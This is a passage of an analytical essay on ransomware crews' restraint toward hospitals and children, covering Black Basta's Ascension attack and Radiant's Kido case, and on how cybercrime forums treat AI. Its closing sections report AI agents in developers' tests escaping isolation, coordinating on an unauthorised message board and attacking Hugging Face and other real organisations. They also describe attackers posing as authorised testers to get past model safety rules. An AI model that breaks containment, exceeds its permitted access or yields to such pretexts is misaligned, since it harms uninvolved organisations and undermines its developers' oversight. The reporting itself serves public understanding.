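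Publicity probably also helps with extortion. The crew tries to get journalists to exaggerate the threat, which puts more pressure on the victim to pay. On 3 October 2025 it named 39 victims at once, including UPS, FedEx and IKEA, according to Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge*.

The crews also have little to lose from exclusion. Nixon says they don't try to build a reputation for keeping promises, and that feuds, betrayals and drug use often make them lose control of their own operations. Crews this disorganized are unlikely to give up a famous victim to protect future income. Their chat groups are short-lived, so no administrator controls a crew's only meeting place. Because Western police can arrest members individually, the others may feel less need to keep one another in line.

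Nixon's account deserves some caution, because the crew has threatened her and her firm advises its victims. Outsiders also hear most about the criminals who want publicity. Some English-speaking criminals may avoid dangerous targets because they fear the police, and they would go unreported. The crews also have some ties to ransomware groups. ReliaQuest reported that Scattered Spider formed a partnership with RansomHub in 2024, in which Scattered Spider's native English speakers helped to trick employees.

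In September 2026 someone using the ShinyHunters name reportedly broke into the leak site of Clop, the group that had promised in 2020 never to attack hospitals. The intruders claimed to have Clop's source code and internal logs, and demanded money and a public apology. Researchers suspected that a rival was using the ShinyHunters name. If the claim was true, one crew had damaged another's brand, which forums rarely manage to do, but nothing suggests that it was punishing Clop for its choice of victims.

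### Attacks on health care

Estimates of health care's share of ransomware victims vary widely by source. Health care made up 15.4 per cent of the cases Coveware handled in early 2025, but 8 per cent of the victims on the leak sites that Check Point monitored from July to September that year. NCC Group put the share at 12 per cent of claimed attacks in October 2026. These figures can't show a trend, because Coveware counts companies that hire it, while the other two count victims that criminals have named.

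Check Point's own figures show no steady rise in health care victims. It reported that in the first quarter of 2026 health care made up 13.0 per cent of the victims of a group called Anubis, 8.3 percentage points above the average for all groups. The average was therefore 4.7 per cent, down from 8 per cent two quarters earlier. The number of health care victims fell from about 127 to about 100, even though total victims rose by a third.

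The largest groups also regained their share of the market that quarter. Health care's share of victims fell as they grew, as expected if bigger groups restrain their affiliates more. But a change in how Check Point classified victims could produce the same result, and two quarters are far too few to establish a pattern.

Counts of attacks on health care later rose again. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported that Comparitech had recorded a significant increase in the third quarter of 2026. Comparitech found that attacks on hospitals and other care providers rose by 8 per cent from October to November, close to the 7.4 per cent rise across all victims, so criminals weren't noticeably singling out providers. Attacks on health care businesses that don't treat patients rose by 41 per cent. Victims had confirmed only 74 of November's 1,122 claimed attacks when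 Comparitech published its figures, and a new group that wants attention has a reason to exaggerate.

### What happens to patients

On 3 June 2024 the Qilin group attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several hospitals in London. Without normal testing, doctors couldn't match blood quickly for transfusions, so the health service appealed for donors of type O, which is safest to give when a patient's blood type is unknown. Two hospital trusts, King's College and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. In June 2025 King's said a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

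That is better evidence than in the Düsseldorf case, where the prosecutor concluded that the woman would probably have died anyway. It still doesn't show that the patient would have lived if the result had come promptly.

In the 2023 paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay set out to estimate deaths across many ransomware attacks. They compiled a database of attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021, linked it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and compared attacked hospitals with others. Patient numbers fell by 17 to 25 per cent in the first week of an attack.

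The economists studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because hospitals under attack turn away ambulances and cancel routine operations, so the patients who do arrive may be sicker or healthier than usual. Normally about 3 in 100 such inpatients died in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 during attacks. The economists estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone harmed by a diverted ambulance. The data end before ALPHV dropped its rules, so they show how dangerous an attack can be but not whether weaker restraint led to more deaths.

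A ransomware attack on one hospital can also overload its neighbours. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Network Open*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego while ransomware disabled a nearby health system for about a month in 2021. They compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and after. Stroke alerts at the two departments rose from 59 before the attack to 102 during it. The study covers only one city and mainly measured crowding and delays.

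### Whether the rules had ever held anyone back

The erosion account assumes that there was some restraint to lose. A rival account is that the rules never bound anyone, and that ALPHV merely stopped pretending to follow them in December 2023. The American Hospital Association reported that its cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, said at the time of the FBI's operation that the group had already attacked numerous hospitals. McKeon reported in *DOJ Disrupts BlackCat Ransomware Variant, Offers Decryption Key to Victims* that ALPHV had claimed an attack in November 2023 on Henry Schein, a large distributor of medical supplies. The earlier hospital pledges also support the sceptics, since several failed within weeks or months.

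But ALPHV's behaviour seems to have changed. ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA* dismisses the gangs' earlier promises as worthless, but describes the group's particular focus on health care as relatively new. Coveware suggested that ALPHV may have tried to exempt health care in earlier quarters and then deliberately stopped. A rule that ALPHV often broke could still have prevented some attacks.

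Some groups continued to announce limits on whom they would attack. Lynx, a ransomware group active in 2024, claimed to avoid hospitals, governments and charities, according to the security company Cyberint. Check Point found in 2025 that Play, one of the larger groups, selectively avoided health care. The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* reports that Black Basta's members privately discussed the danger of attacking the wrong victim, and banned attacks on hospitals after hitting the American hospital chain Ascension in May 2024. This looks more like uneven restraint than the collapse of a norm that everybody once obeyed.

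The best test would compare ALPHV's victims before and after 19 December 2023, including those that paid and never appeared on its leak site. If health care's share of victims rose from, say, 10 to 30 per cent for ALPHV but stayed at 10 per cent for other groups, the old rule had probably restrained some affiliates. If ALPHV's share barely changed, the rule had little effect. The FBI could probably assemble much of the earlier list, since it offered decryption to more than 500 of those victims.

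LockBit's records could help in a similar way. British police hold the systems they seized in February 2024, and the database that leaked later contains records of victims, ransomware builds and negotiation chats from December 2024 to April 2025. Researchers could look for cases where affiliates had access to a hospital but didn't encrypt it, and check whether these became rarer. They would have to allow for hospitals with better defences, because a failed attack would look much like one that somebody called off.

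Login prices would also provide evidence, without relying on what criminals say about their motives. If ransomware rules made hospitals hard to exploit, initial access brokers should have sold hospital logins for less than logins to companies of similar size and income. That discount should have shrunk after ALPHV lifted its limits.

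## Restraint under test: the Ascension hospitals in 2024 and the Kido nurseries in 2025

In May 2024 members of the ransomware group Black Basta argued privately about what to do with Ascension, an American hospital chain whose systems they had just encrypted. In September 2025 a new group called Radiant published photographs of children at Kido's London nurseries, then removed them about a week later. Some of what the criminals said while they were still deciding has survived in these cases. In most earlier ones, outsiders had to guess the criminals' reasons from their later announcements.

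The Black Basta messages come from the logs that someone leaked in February 2025 after accusing the group of attacking Russian banks.

### What the group knew beforehand

Ascension is a Catholic health system with 136 hospitals. *BlackBasta Leaks*, a study of Black Basta's leaked chats by the security researcher BushidoToken, reports that the group was gathering information on Ascension by 3 November 2023, when members shared the email addresses of 14 employees. That month a member called SS found a remote login that an affiliated hospital had left exposed. eSentire, a security company that also analysed the chats, reports that a colleague asked GG, who seems to have led the group, "Doesn't it bother you that it's a church?" and that GG said no.

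The question was about religion, and someone indifferent to religion can still care about patients. But GG knew the target was a hospital and went on to map several hundred links from it to other networks.

Two exchanges in March 2024 show that GG did rule out some targets, either because they wouldn't pay or because they were in countries that mattered to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. When a member suggested a French pharmacy, GG turned it down because "France doesn't pay". Then Tinker, who handled negotiations, passed on a warning from an acquaintance in another ransomware group, BlackSuit. The acquaintance said the FSB was looking for GG and had questions about attacks on "friendly countries". GG replied that the group never attacked them, though it might sometimes probe China without going further. He therefore already had a firm rule about these countries, but apparently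 none about hospitals.

### From the first headlines to the free decryptor

Black Basta launched its ransomware against Ascension on 8 May 2024. GG said that Ascension had more than 12,000 servers and that the attackers had copied over 1.4 terabytes of data. Ascension diverted ambulances, closed pharmacies and went back to pen and paper.

On 9 May members noticed that CBS News was covering the attack, which seemed to surprise GG. He wrote about cancer patients suffering, but BushidoToken couldn't tell whether he was sincere or sarcastic.

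Tinker asked to run the negotiation and wrote an unusually long message about the risks. He expected the FBI and CISA to get involved. He believed that the National Security Agency had attacked Trickbot's servers four years earlier, and he recalled the FBI's more recent takedown of Qakbot, another malware network. He feared that people would call the attack terrorism if a patient died. He also worried that Black Basta's ties to Conti, which was under sanctions, might stop Ascension from paying.

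He answered with a bargaining plan. He would normally open at 3 per cent of the victim's annual revenue. This time he proposed giving Ascension the decryptor free, to keep the attack from becoming political, and then demanding tens of millions of dollars, or more than $100 million, for the stolen data. Conti had treated Ireland's health service in much the same way, and Black Basta's members included people from Conti. GG suggested telling Ascension that the gang had taken 3 terabytes of data, about twice the real amount.

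The tone seems to have changed after Tinker described a Reddit post by an Ascension doctor, according to SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings*. The doctor had needed six hours to move a patient to palliative care and get a prescription for morphine. A member called nn, who had apparently just found out that Ascension was a group of hospitals, wanted to hand over the decryptor immediately. GG was inclined to agree, and thought the FBI and CISA were bound to come after Black Basta. Nickolas, who often worked with GG, feared sanctions, indictments and hacking by the authorities. He recommended checking all the group's servers and changing its name. Tinker wrote that he didn't want to go to hell over the death of a child with a heart defect.

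Tinker also brought up Colonial Pipeline. He thought Russia had gone after ransomware criminals because Vladimir Putin wanted to calm the dispute with Washington in 2021. Tinker evidently still counted the arrests of January 2022 among the risks more than two years later. But he raised them only after the hospitals had lost their systems, so they may not have influenced the choice of victim.

On 11 May BleepingComputer named Black Basta as the attacker. By 13 May GG had supplied the decryptor.

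### What Ascension got back

At first GG still wanted payment for the data. eSentire quotes a message in which the group told a health care provider, which eSentire doesn't name, that disrupting care "wasn't our goal" and that the provider would have to pay for its data. The message mentions diverted ambulances, which fits Ascension. GG later sent a password-protected archive and a screenshot that supposedly showed the group deleting the stolen data.

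BushidoToken concludes from this that Ascension probably paid nothing and that Black Basta returned and deleted the data. The first conclusion is plausible, although a payment arranged elsewhere might not appear in the chats. The evidence that the data was returned and deleted is much weaker. As BushidoToken describes it, the archive seems to have held a list of the files rather than the files themselves. A screenshot can't rule out a second copy, and GG had been ready to lie to Ascension about how much he had taken.

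Even if the attackers did delete the patient data, they had already seen it, and it covered up to 5.6 million people by HIPAA Journal's count. Ascension said it found no evidence that the attackers reached its electronic health records. Although it had the decryptor within days, it needed about six weeks to restore access to those records and resume normal operations.

### A new brand, kept secret from colleagues

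GG described his feelings most fully in a private chat with a programmer. He said the group had hit health care by accident and that he didn't want people to suffer. "We're pentesters, not murderers," he wrote, and asked how he could live with himself if children or cancer patients were harmed. He had called a meeting at the office and announced that the group would replace its SIM cards, its private network connections and all its working servers.

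The word "accident" is hard to accept after the exchange in November. But Black Basta looked up at least 380 companies on the business directory ZoomInfo in the period the leak covers, so GG could conceivably have lost track of one of them in six months.

GG then offered the programmer a secret job writing new ransomware based on Conti's source code, along with a leak site and a control panel, while Black Basta carried on. GG told him to keep it from nn and everyone else, but soon told people in another chat about the rebrand himself, adding that a colleague called YY shouldn't know.

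GG's terms are rare evidence of what a new criminal identity costs. The programmer would receive a $100,000 bonus from the first ransom and 5 per cent of each payout. The bonus happens to match the invented figure of $0.1 million used in the earlier algebra for an excluded offender's cost of returning, though it leaves out the new servers and the value of the old name. YY was getting 10 per cent, and GG called the new programmer much stronger. If the new man was to replace YY, the rebrand would have saved GG $50,000 on every $1 million of ransom. eSentire interprets this as a leader undercutting his colleagues to protect himself. GG's guilt may still have been real, but he quickly found an advantage in the crisis.

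Tinker and GG also seem to have disagreed about whether good behaviour would help. Tinker's plan assumed that a free decryptor would reduce the state's response, as it would under a conditional crackdown. GG thought the group could no longer clear itself of the attack, and he prepared to abandon the brand. Yet he still gave the decryptor away. If he expected no leniency, fear alone gave him little reason to do that, so guilt or a remaining hope of leniency probably played some part.

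Any rebrand was slow to replace the old name. Black Basta was still naming victims in January 2025, eight months later.

BushidoToken takes the chats as proof that Western pressure on Russian gangs is working, and suggests that hospitals publicise attacks so that the criminals realise what they have done. The chats show that the pressure frightened the gang's members, but only after the attack. GG's order to leave hospitals alone in future is weak evidence that anyone did, and eSentire doubts that Black Basta generally avoided attacking health care. Publicity did not help the French hospital at Corbeil-Essonnes, whose patients' data LockBit published in 2022.

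### How Radiant published the children's profiles and withdrew them

Radiant stole data on about 8,000 children from Kido, a nursery chain with 18 sites in and around London. It had bought access to an employee's computer from an initial access broker. It wanted about £600,000 in bitcoin and phoned parents to get them to pressure the company.

The order of events matters because Radiant faced the press, the public, the police and other criminals within a few days. Cyber Daily's *Unrepentant hackers target children, parents in UK childcare hack* (2025) dates the first listing to 24 September, while the BBC reports that the profiles appeared a day later.

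| Date in 2025 | Radiant | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Contacts the BBC about the theft | – |
| 24 or 25 September | Publishes profiles of ten children | Britain's fraud-reporting service refers the attack to London police on the 25th |
| By 29 September | Publishes ten more profiles | Public condemnation grows |
| By 2 October | Blurs the photographs, then removes the profiles | – |
| 1 October | Says on RAMP that it has deleted the data | A member of the Nova gang tells it not to attack children |
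| 2 October | BBC reports its apology | Kido confirms that the published data has gone |
| 7 October | – | Police arrest two 17-year-olds |

Radiant had sought attention. After it published the first profiles, the BBC asked whether it felt guilty, and it answered, "We do it for money, not for anything other than money." But the BBC's *Nursery hackers threaten to publish more children's profiles online* reported that Radiant also said it wouldn't target pre-schools again because the attention had been too great. So Radiant had already decided to avoid such victims before the exchange with Nova, though it was still trying to make Kido pay.

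Nova sells hacking services to other criminals. On 1 October one of its members wrote to Radiant on RAMP, the forum that openly allowed ransomware: "reputation important, don't attack child right". Radiant replied that it no longer allowed such attacks and had deleted any data on people under 19. The Guardian's *Kido nursery hackers say they have deleted stolen data* (2025) describes the exchange, based on screenshots taken by analysts at the security company Sophos.

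Radiant replied that it had already deleted the data, so Nova's public message may have come too late to cause the deletion. Other criminals could have complained earlier in private. Briefly's *Ransom scum delete kids' info after other crims call foul* says that Radiant itself attributed the removal to pressure from other ransomware groups. If any of them threatened Radiant, they didn't do so in the public exchange, where Nova's message reads as advice and doesn't threaten a ban or anything worse. Radiant also had a reason to credit its peers, since a new group looks more like an established one if it says it listened to other criminals than if it seems to have panicked over bad press.

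Nobody has publicly verified that Radiant destroyed the data. Kido confirmed only that the profiles were no longer on the website, and said it was working to confirm permanent deletion. Malwarebytes' *From threats to apology, hackers pull child data offline after public backlash* (2025) points out that the only evidence of deletion is the criminals' word. The leak site stayed online and had a new search bar for finding future victims.

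### What the two groups had to lose

Like the groups that XSS and Exploit banned in 2021, both offenders had brands that other criminals could recognize, though the brands didn't reveal the people behind them. Radiant posted on RAMP under its own name, so Nova's member knew where to complain.

Black Basta had much more to protect than Radiant. SecurityWeek had earlier reported that the group took over $100 million from 90 victims, an average of more than $1.1 million each. Radiant's site listed no other victims, and The Record's *Teenagers arrested in England over cyberattack on nursery chain Kido* describes the site as a basic template. If Radiant had been banned, it would have lost a name that was worth almost nothing.

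That makes it a little surprising that Radiant listened to anyone. It may have cared about future income, since it had told the BBC that Kido would not be its last attack. Rebecca Taylor, a researcher at Sophos, says that groups need credibility to make victims pay, and that stealing children's data had ruined Radiant's. But a group with one known victim could easily change its name, so fear of the police seems at least as likely a motive. Several companies and individuals were so disturbed by the photographs that they offered to help the investigation.

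Radiant had told Pearson, a Reuters journalist, that it was in Russia. The Metropolitan Police's *Two arrested by the Met following nursery cyber-attack* reports that police arrested two boys in Bishop's Stortford, about 40 miles north of London, 12 days after the referral. The boys were held on suspicion of computer misuse and blackmail, which doesn't establish that either belonged to Radiant. If they did, they were within easy reach of the police, who didn't need Nova's help.

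In The Express Tribune's *Hackers apologize after stealing nursery school data following massive public backlash* (2025), Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says that Russian-speaking cybercriminals treat attacks on children as taboo, partly because such attacks attract attention. Nova's message fits that. But criminals may find a taboo easier to enforce against beginners than against established groups. In March 2023 ALPHV published clinical photographs of breast cancer patients to extort a Pennsylvania health network. Their publication caused disgust, but ALPHV remained a leading group until the FBI disrupted it that December.

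### Fear, guilt and reputation in their own words

Fear of the state has the strongest support in the Black Basta chats. Several members raised it independently, in private, and named the agencies and penalties they expected. None of them suggested that other ransomware groups would punish Black Basta. The pressure they described came from the FBI, the intelligence agencies and possibly the Russian government. The case is therefore much better evidence that retaliation frightens offenders than that it makes criminals police each other.

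Some evidence also points to guilt. The timing of that guilt looks suspicious, because patients suffer in an attack whether or not CBS reports it, and GG expressed no concern for them in November. But members also learned what they had done from news reports and the doctor's post, so the timing would also fit a sincere change of heart. Fear was enough to produce Tinker's first plan, which was to provide a free decryptor and demand a huge sum for the data. Guilt may explain why GG went further and apparently dropped the demand, but so could the threat of sanctions, since Tinker already doubted that Ascension would be able to pay.

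Radiant's words are weaker evidence of scruples. It told the BBC, "We are sorry for hurting kids," but only after Kido had refused to pay and the country had spent a week condemning the attack. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the BBC's *Hackers say they have deleted children's pictures and data after nursery attack*, called the reversal "more about pragmatism than morality". The extortion attempt had probably already failed, and Radiant lost whatever it had paid the broker. Nova's member didn't mention the police. He gave reputation as the reason to leave children alone, by which he might have meant standing among criminals, credibility with victims, or both.

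### The Transport for London hackers

The attackers in a 2026 British court case seem to have hesitated much less. Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, pleaded guilty over an August 2024 attack on Transport for London, the capital's public transport authority. KrebsOnSecurity's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026) describes both as key members of Scattered Spider. Flowers also admitted conspiring to hack two American health care providers, SSM Health and Sutter Health, in September 2024.

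The pair were in constant contact during the intrusion and discussed "nuking access" to the servers as they left, according to LBC's *'They had the keys to the kingdom'*. Flowers livestreamed Jubair at work. The attack caused £29 million in damage, and the prosecutor, Mark Fenhalls, said it ended only because Transport for London threw them out.

Prosecutors pick the messages that make defendants look worst, whereas the Black Basta leak covers a year of ordinary conversation. The two young men may have had doubts that nobody read out in court. But their access could have shut down London's transport network, and according to the prosecution they didn't choose to stop.

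## How criminal forums have received AI, and who was blamed for AI agents' attacks, 2022 to 2026

If criminals expected AI to bring a crackdown, they would probably complain about it on their forums, as some complained about ransomware after WannaCry in 2017 and the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021. Their complaints about AI are mostly that it produces bad posts or might get its users caught. When AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps without asking a person at each step) attacked real organisations without permission in 2026, officials directed their response mainly at the companies that had built them.

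### Nearly 98,000 forum threads

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. That number overstates how much criminals talk about AI, because one post containing a word as common as "model" was enough to include a whole thread.

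Software then sorted the threads into 122 topics. Only 11 concerned AI, and within these the researchers never counted more than 100 threads in a month. The software missed a good deal, though; in a check on six AI-themed boards, it couldn't place 44 per cent of the threads in any topic. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads themselves: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that an AI model had picked as relevant to coding with AI. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The AI model's selection would have been misleading by itself because it was mostly long conversations about coding, which are rare on these forums.

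Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the "stand-alone complex", agents automate most of what a gang does, so one person can buy the whole operation as a product. In "vibercrime", criminals use chatbots for coding and paperwork while the trade stays much as it is. The evidence fell somewhat short of even vibercrime. AI saved skilled programmers some time, but beginners got more out of the ready-made scripts that criminals have traded for years. AI helped most in businesses with tiny returns, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. By late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, the tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, often stopped working within a week.

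The researchers found almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of cybercrime, such as managing hacked computers or cashing out, and no market for such services. Forum members had hardly begun to talk about agents, so they had little occasion to propose a rule against them.

The study dismisses scenarios in which an AI escapes its developer and takes over money, computers and infrastructure as "effectively science fiction", and finds little sign that current models are heading that way. But forum posts are poor evidence for this, because they show what ordinary criminals do with commercial chatbots, while an escape would more likely start with a developer's most capable models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked another company. They came nowhere near taking over infrastructure, but "science fiction" now looks like too strong a description.

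### The more selective forums

Anyone could join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also covered XSS, Exploit and RAMP, where many of the more serious criminals traded. They searched the archive of the security company Flare for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads. They kept 163, excluding irrelevant threads, pornography, cryptocurrency investment schemes and bare lists of free tools. The 163 threads contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

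They concluded that criminals were still curious about AI and experimenting with it. A small group of innovators was trying it for scam calls, spam and even negotiating with ransomware victims, while most others were asking whether any of it worked.

In March 2025 Exploit members asked for a section devoted to AI, with one complaining that they were lagging behind, and the forum created it. Exploit had by then banned ransomware advertising for nearly four years, so its managers were willing to exclude something they considered dangerous, and they evidently didn't see AI that way.

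### What members object to

About 17.6 per cent of the material that Dupont and colleagues coded expressed some concern about AI. Doubts about its value made up 8.8 per cent of the material, complaints about the quality of information 4.8 per cent, fears about operational security (a criminal's precautions against being identified) 3.2 per cent, and flat rejection 0.8 per cent. These percentages fit a total of 250 coded passages better than 163 threads. If the total was 250, operational security came up about eight times.

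Members who complain about quality say that people post AI-written text to look knowledgeable. On one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, a member said, in effect, that he came for human company and could talk to a chatbot elsewhere. Some forum owners nevertheless added their own chatbots to revive interest. On at least one forum, members reported that accounts that criticised the owner too harshly were disappearing. Bad posts harm everyone who uses a forum, but this harm has nothing to do with the state, and members of a legal forum might make the same complaint.

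Some of the doubts about AI's value came from people whose income it threatened. One programmer argued that good malware needs original thinking, then admitted that he was probably trying to protect his job. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which draws mainly on posts from early 2026, found forum members worried that AI would take work away from people who write malware and scripts. Palmer (2026) notes in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* that many employees in legitimate jobs have the same fear. This fear could one day give skilled criminals a reason to support a ban on AI, though their motive would be to protect their prices.

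The worry about exposure is more practical. Members believed that OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, cooperate with the police. One XSS member advised others to "always think that you have been summoned to the police station" when opening a chat with an AI. Members also suspected that criminal AI services might be police traps or might steal their customers' data. They had some reason to be careful. A 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription details of roughly 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

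A careless user mostly endangers himself, though, so other criminals have little reason to police him. He can also reduce the risk on his own by running a downloaded model on a rented server, where no AI company keeps logs.

Neither study reports a member objecting that AI brings police attention to everyone, the only objection that would resemble the norms against attacking hospitals or pipelines. A contributor to a French forum came fairly close when he called it frightening that a beginner could get such powerful tools, but he didn't mention the police. In 2024 the purported makers of one criminal chatbot complained that the press was harming them by exaggerating what the chatbot could do. They were defending their own product, which they described as just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and didn't claim that the publicity had hurt other criminals.

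That is weak evidence against such a norm, since neither team was looking for one. The teams could easily have filed a few relevant posts under operational security, and criminals might discuss the matter only in private. Future posts may also be less reliable. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the authorities could plant stories on forums about criminals exposed by AI. Researchers would then struggle to tell whether a warning about AI came from a frightened criminal or a police officer.

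### What changed during 2026

Hughes and colleagues claim only that AI had not disrupted the structure of cybercrime by the end of 2025, and they say some innovation might spread in 2026. In a summary published by the University of Edinburgh in May 2026, Collier told industry "don't panic yet". He thought the immediate danger came from companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals can attack with little skill.

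By the autumn there was more reason to worry about criminals' own tools. The security company Bitsight tracked 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents and two related technical terms rose by 67 per cent, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49 per cent. Bitsight thinks takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall, and the FBI had seized the forum RAMP just before the count began. The rise in AI mentions could include complaints as well as enthusiasm.

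Sales are more informative. Hughes and colleagues found no serious criminal tools on the market that incorporated a language model. In 2026 a seller on a restricted forum offered MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen access to commercial AI models, so the account's owner pays for the attack. The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight couldn't verify the claim. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products that sellers advertise as AI-powered, though he adds that advertising doesn't mean adoption.

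PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels for an AI hacking system called Cairn that were probably connected to malicious activity. The targets included websites of the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Some attackers apparently had more victims than they could handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, which relays a Reuters report, describes an American company that was ready to give in and received the reply "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently".

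The 2025 data are therefore probably a poor guide to how much criminals were using agents by late 2026, though they may be a better guide to attitudes. Sophos describes a post by the administrator of Rehub, a forum that allows ransomware advertising, about someone who had used Claude to attack Mexican government networks. Attacking a government is likely to attract retaliation, yet Sophos mentions no objection. Members went on to discuss and exchange stolen Claude code. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for public release, some established members doubted the claim and others speculated about what they could do with AI.

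Sophos chose these posts as illustrations, so other forum members may have objected. No published study appears to cover how forums reacted when developers' own agents carried out attacks later that year.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Anthropic reported two such campaigns in 2025. In August it described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Anthropic said AI had let one person do the work of a team. Like the lone ransomware operators, he therefore had no partner who could expel him.

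In November Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions, and said that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Dupont and colleagues note that Claude's fabrications hindered the attackers. Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical and cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. The campaign relied on existing hacking tools, which Claude coordinated, so it's better evidence of scale than of new techniques.

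In those campaigns a person chose the victims, but nobody chose the victim when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking ability, and they were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. The involvement of hundreds of agents does not suggest that they were cautious. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

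Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported on 30 July. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, according to Reuters.

None of these agents was rogue in the full sense, because they ran inside their developers' tests and the developers could shut them down.

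### Who faced the consequences

| Attack | Who directed the AI | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | A criminal | Anthropic closed his accounts |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | Anthropic closed the accounts and worked with the authorities |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody ordered the attack; the agents were in an OpenAI test | OpenAI paused some training; a senator opened an inquiry into the company |
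| Three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Nobody ordered the attacks; the agents were in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| Alleged campaign against more than 400 Latin American financial organisations, 2026 | Unidentified attackers | Anthropic revoked a credential; xAI began investigating |

The security company Straiker reported the Latin American case, and nobody has independently confirmed it for all the alleged targets. According to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, the attackers got past the models' safety rules by posing as authorised security testers. When a model still refused, they used prewritten attack code.

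OpenAI's first pause, announced in August, lasted two weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped most other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this second pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, they and four other technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits.

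Some of the pressure was not retaliation for these attacks. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories by September, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Criminals escaped blame for the laboratory incidents because the companies behind them had admitted responsibility and mostly had offices in the United States, so the authorities could easily find them. If AI companies come to expect that one company's failure will bring inquiries and new obligations for the whole industry, they will all have a reason to police each other's agents. If an agent had no identifiable developer or owner, investigators might instead pursue whoever sells it servers or does business with it.

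### Police action against criminals since October 2026

American and European police continued to act against criminal services in the last months of 2026, but none of the reported operations was a response to an attack by an AI agent. In October the FBI seized the domain of Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting company, meaning one that promises criminals it will ignore complaints and police requests. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, reports that prosecutors focused on child abuse and money laundering. According to TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*, police obtained information on more than 3,000 customers but had announced no arrests.

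Virtualine advertised its servers for any illegal activity except terrorism and child abuse material. Prosecutors allege that it kept serving a forum that sold sexual images of minors after authorities in three countries had complained. A hosting company could just as easily publish a rule against rogue AI agents and then ignore it.

In another round of Operation Endgame in November, police in nine countries took down servers behind three malware operations that had helped ransomware gangs get into networks. They recovered more than 6 million stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

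The closest case involves KillSec, a ransomware group whose suspected main operator was 16. Gulf News' *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old* reports three provisional arrests and an investigation into around 1,000 suspected attacks. KillSec used AI to build its infrastructure and find victims. But police were pursuing the people behind an ordinary extortion business, and would presumably have done so even if those people had written all the code themselves.

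ARTEX, an AI hacking system, is more likely to provoke a wider response. A Chinese engineer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers were using it. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that the developer disowned the misuse the next day and stopped publishing the code. But copies, translations and rebranded versions were already circulating, and he could not recall them.

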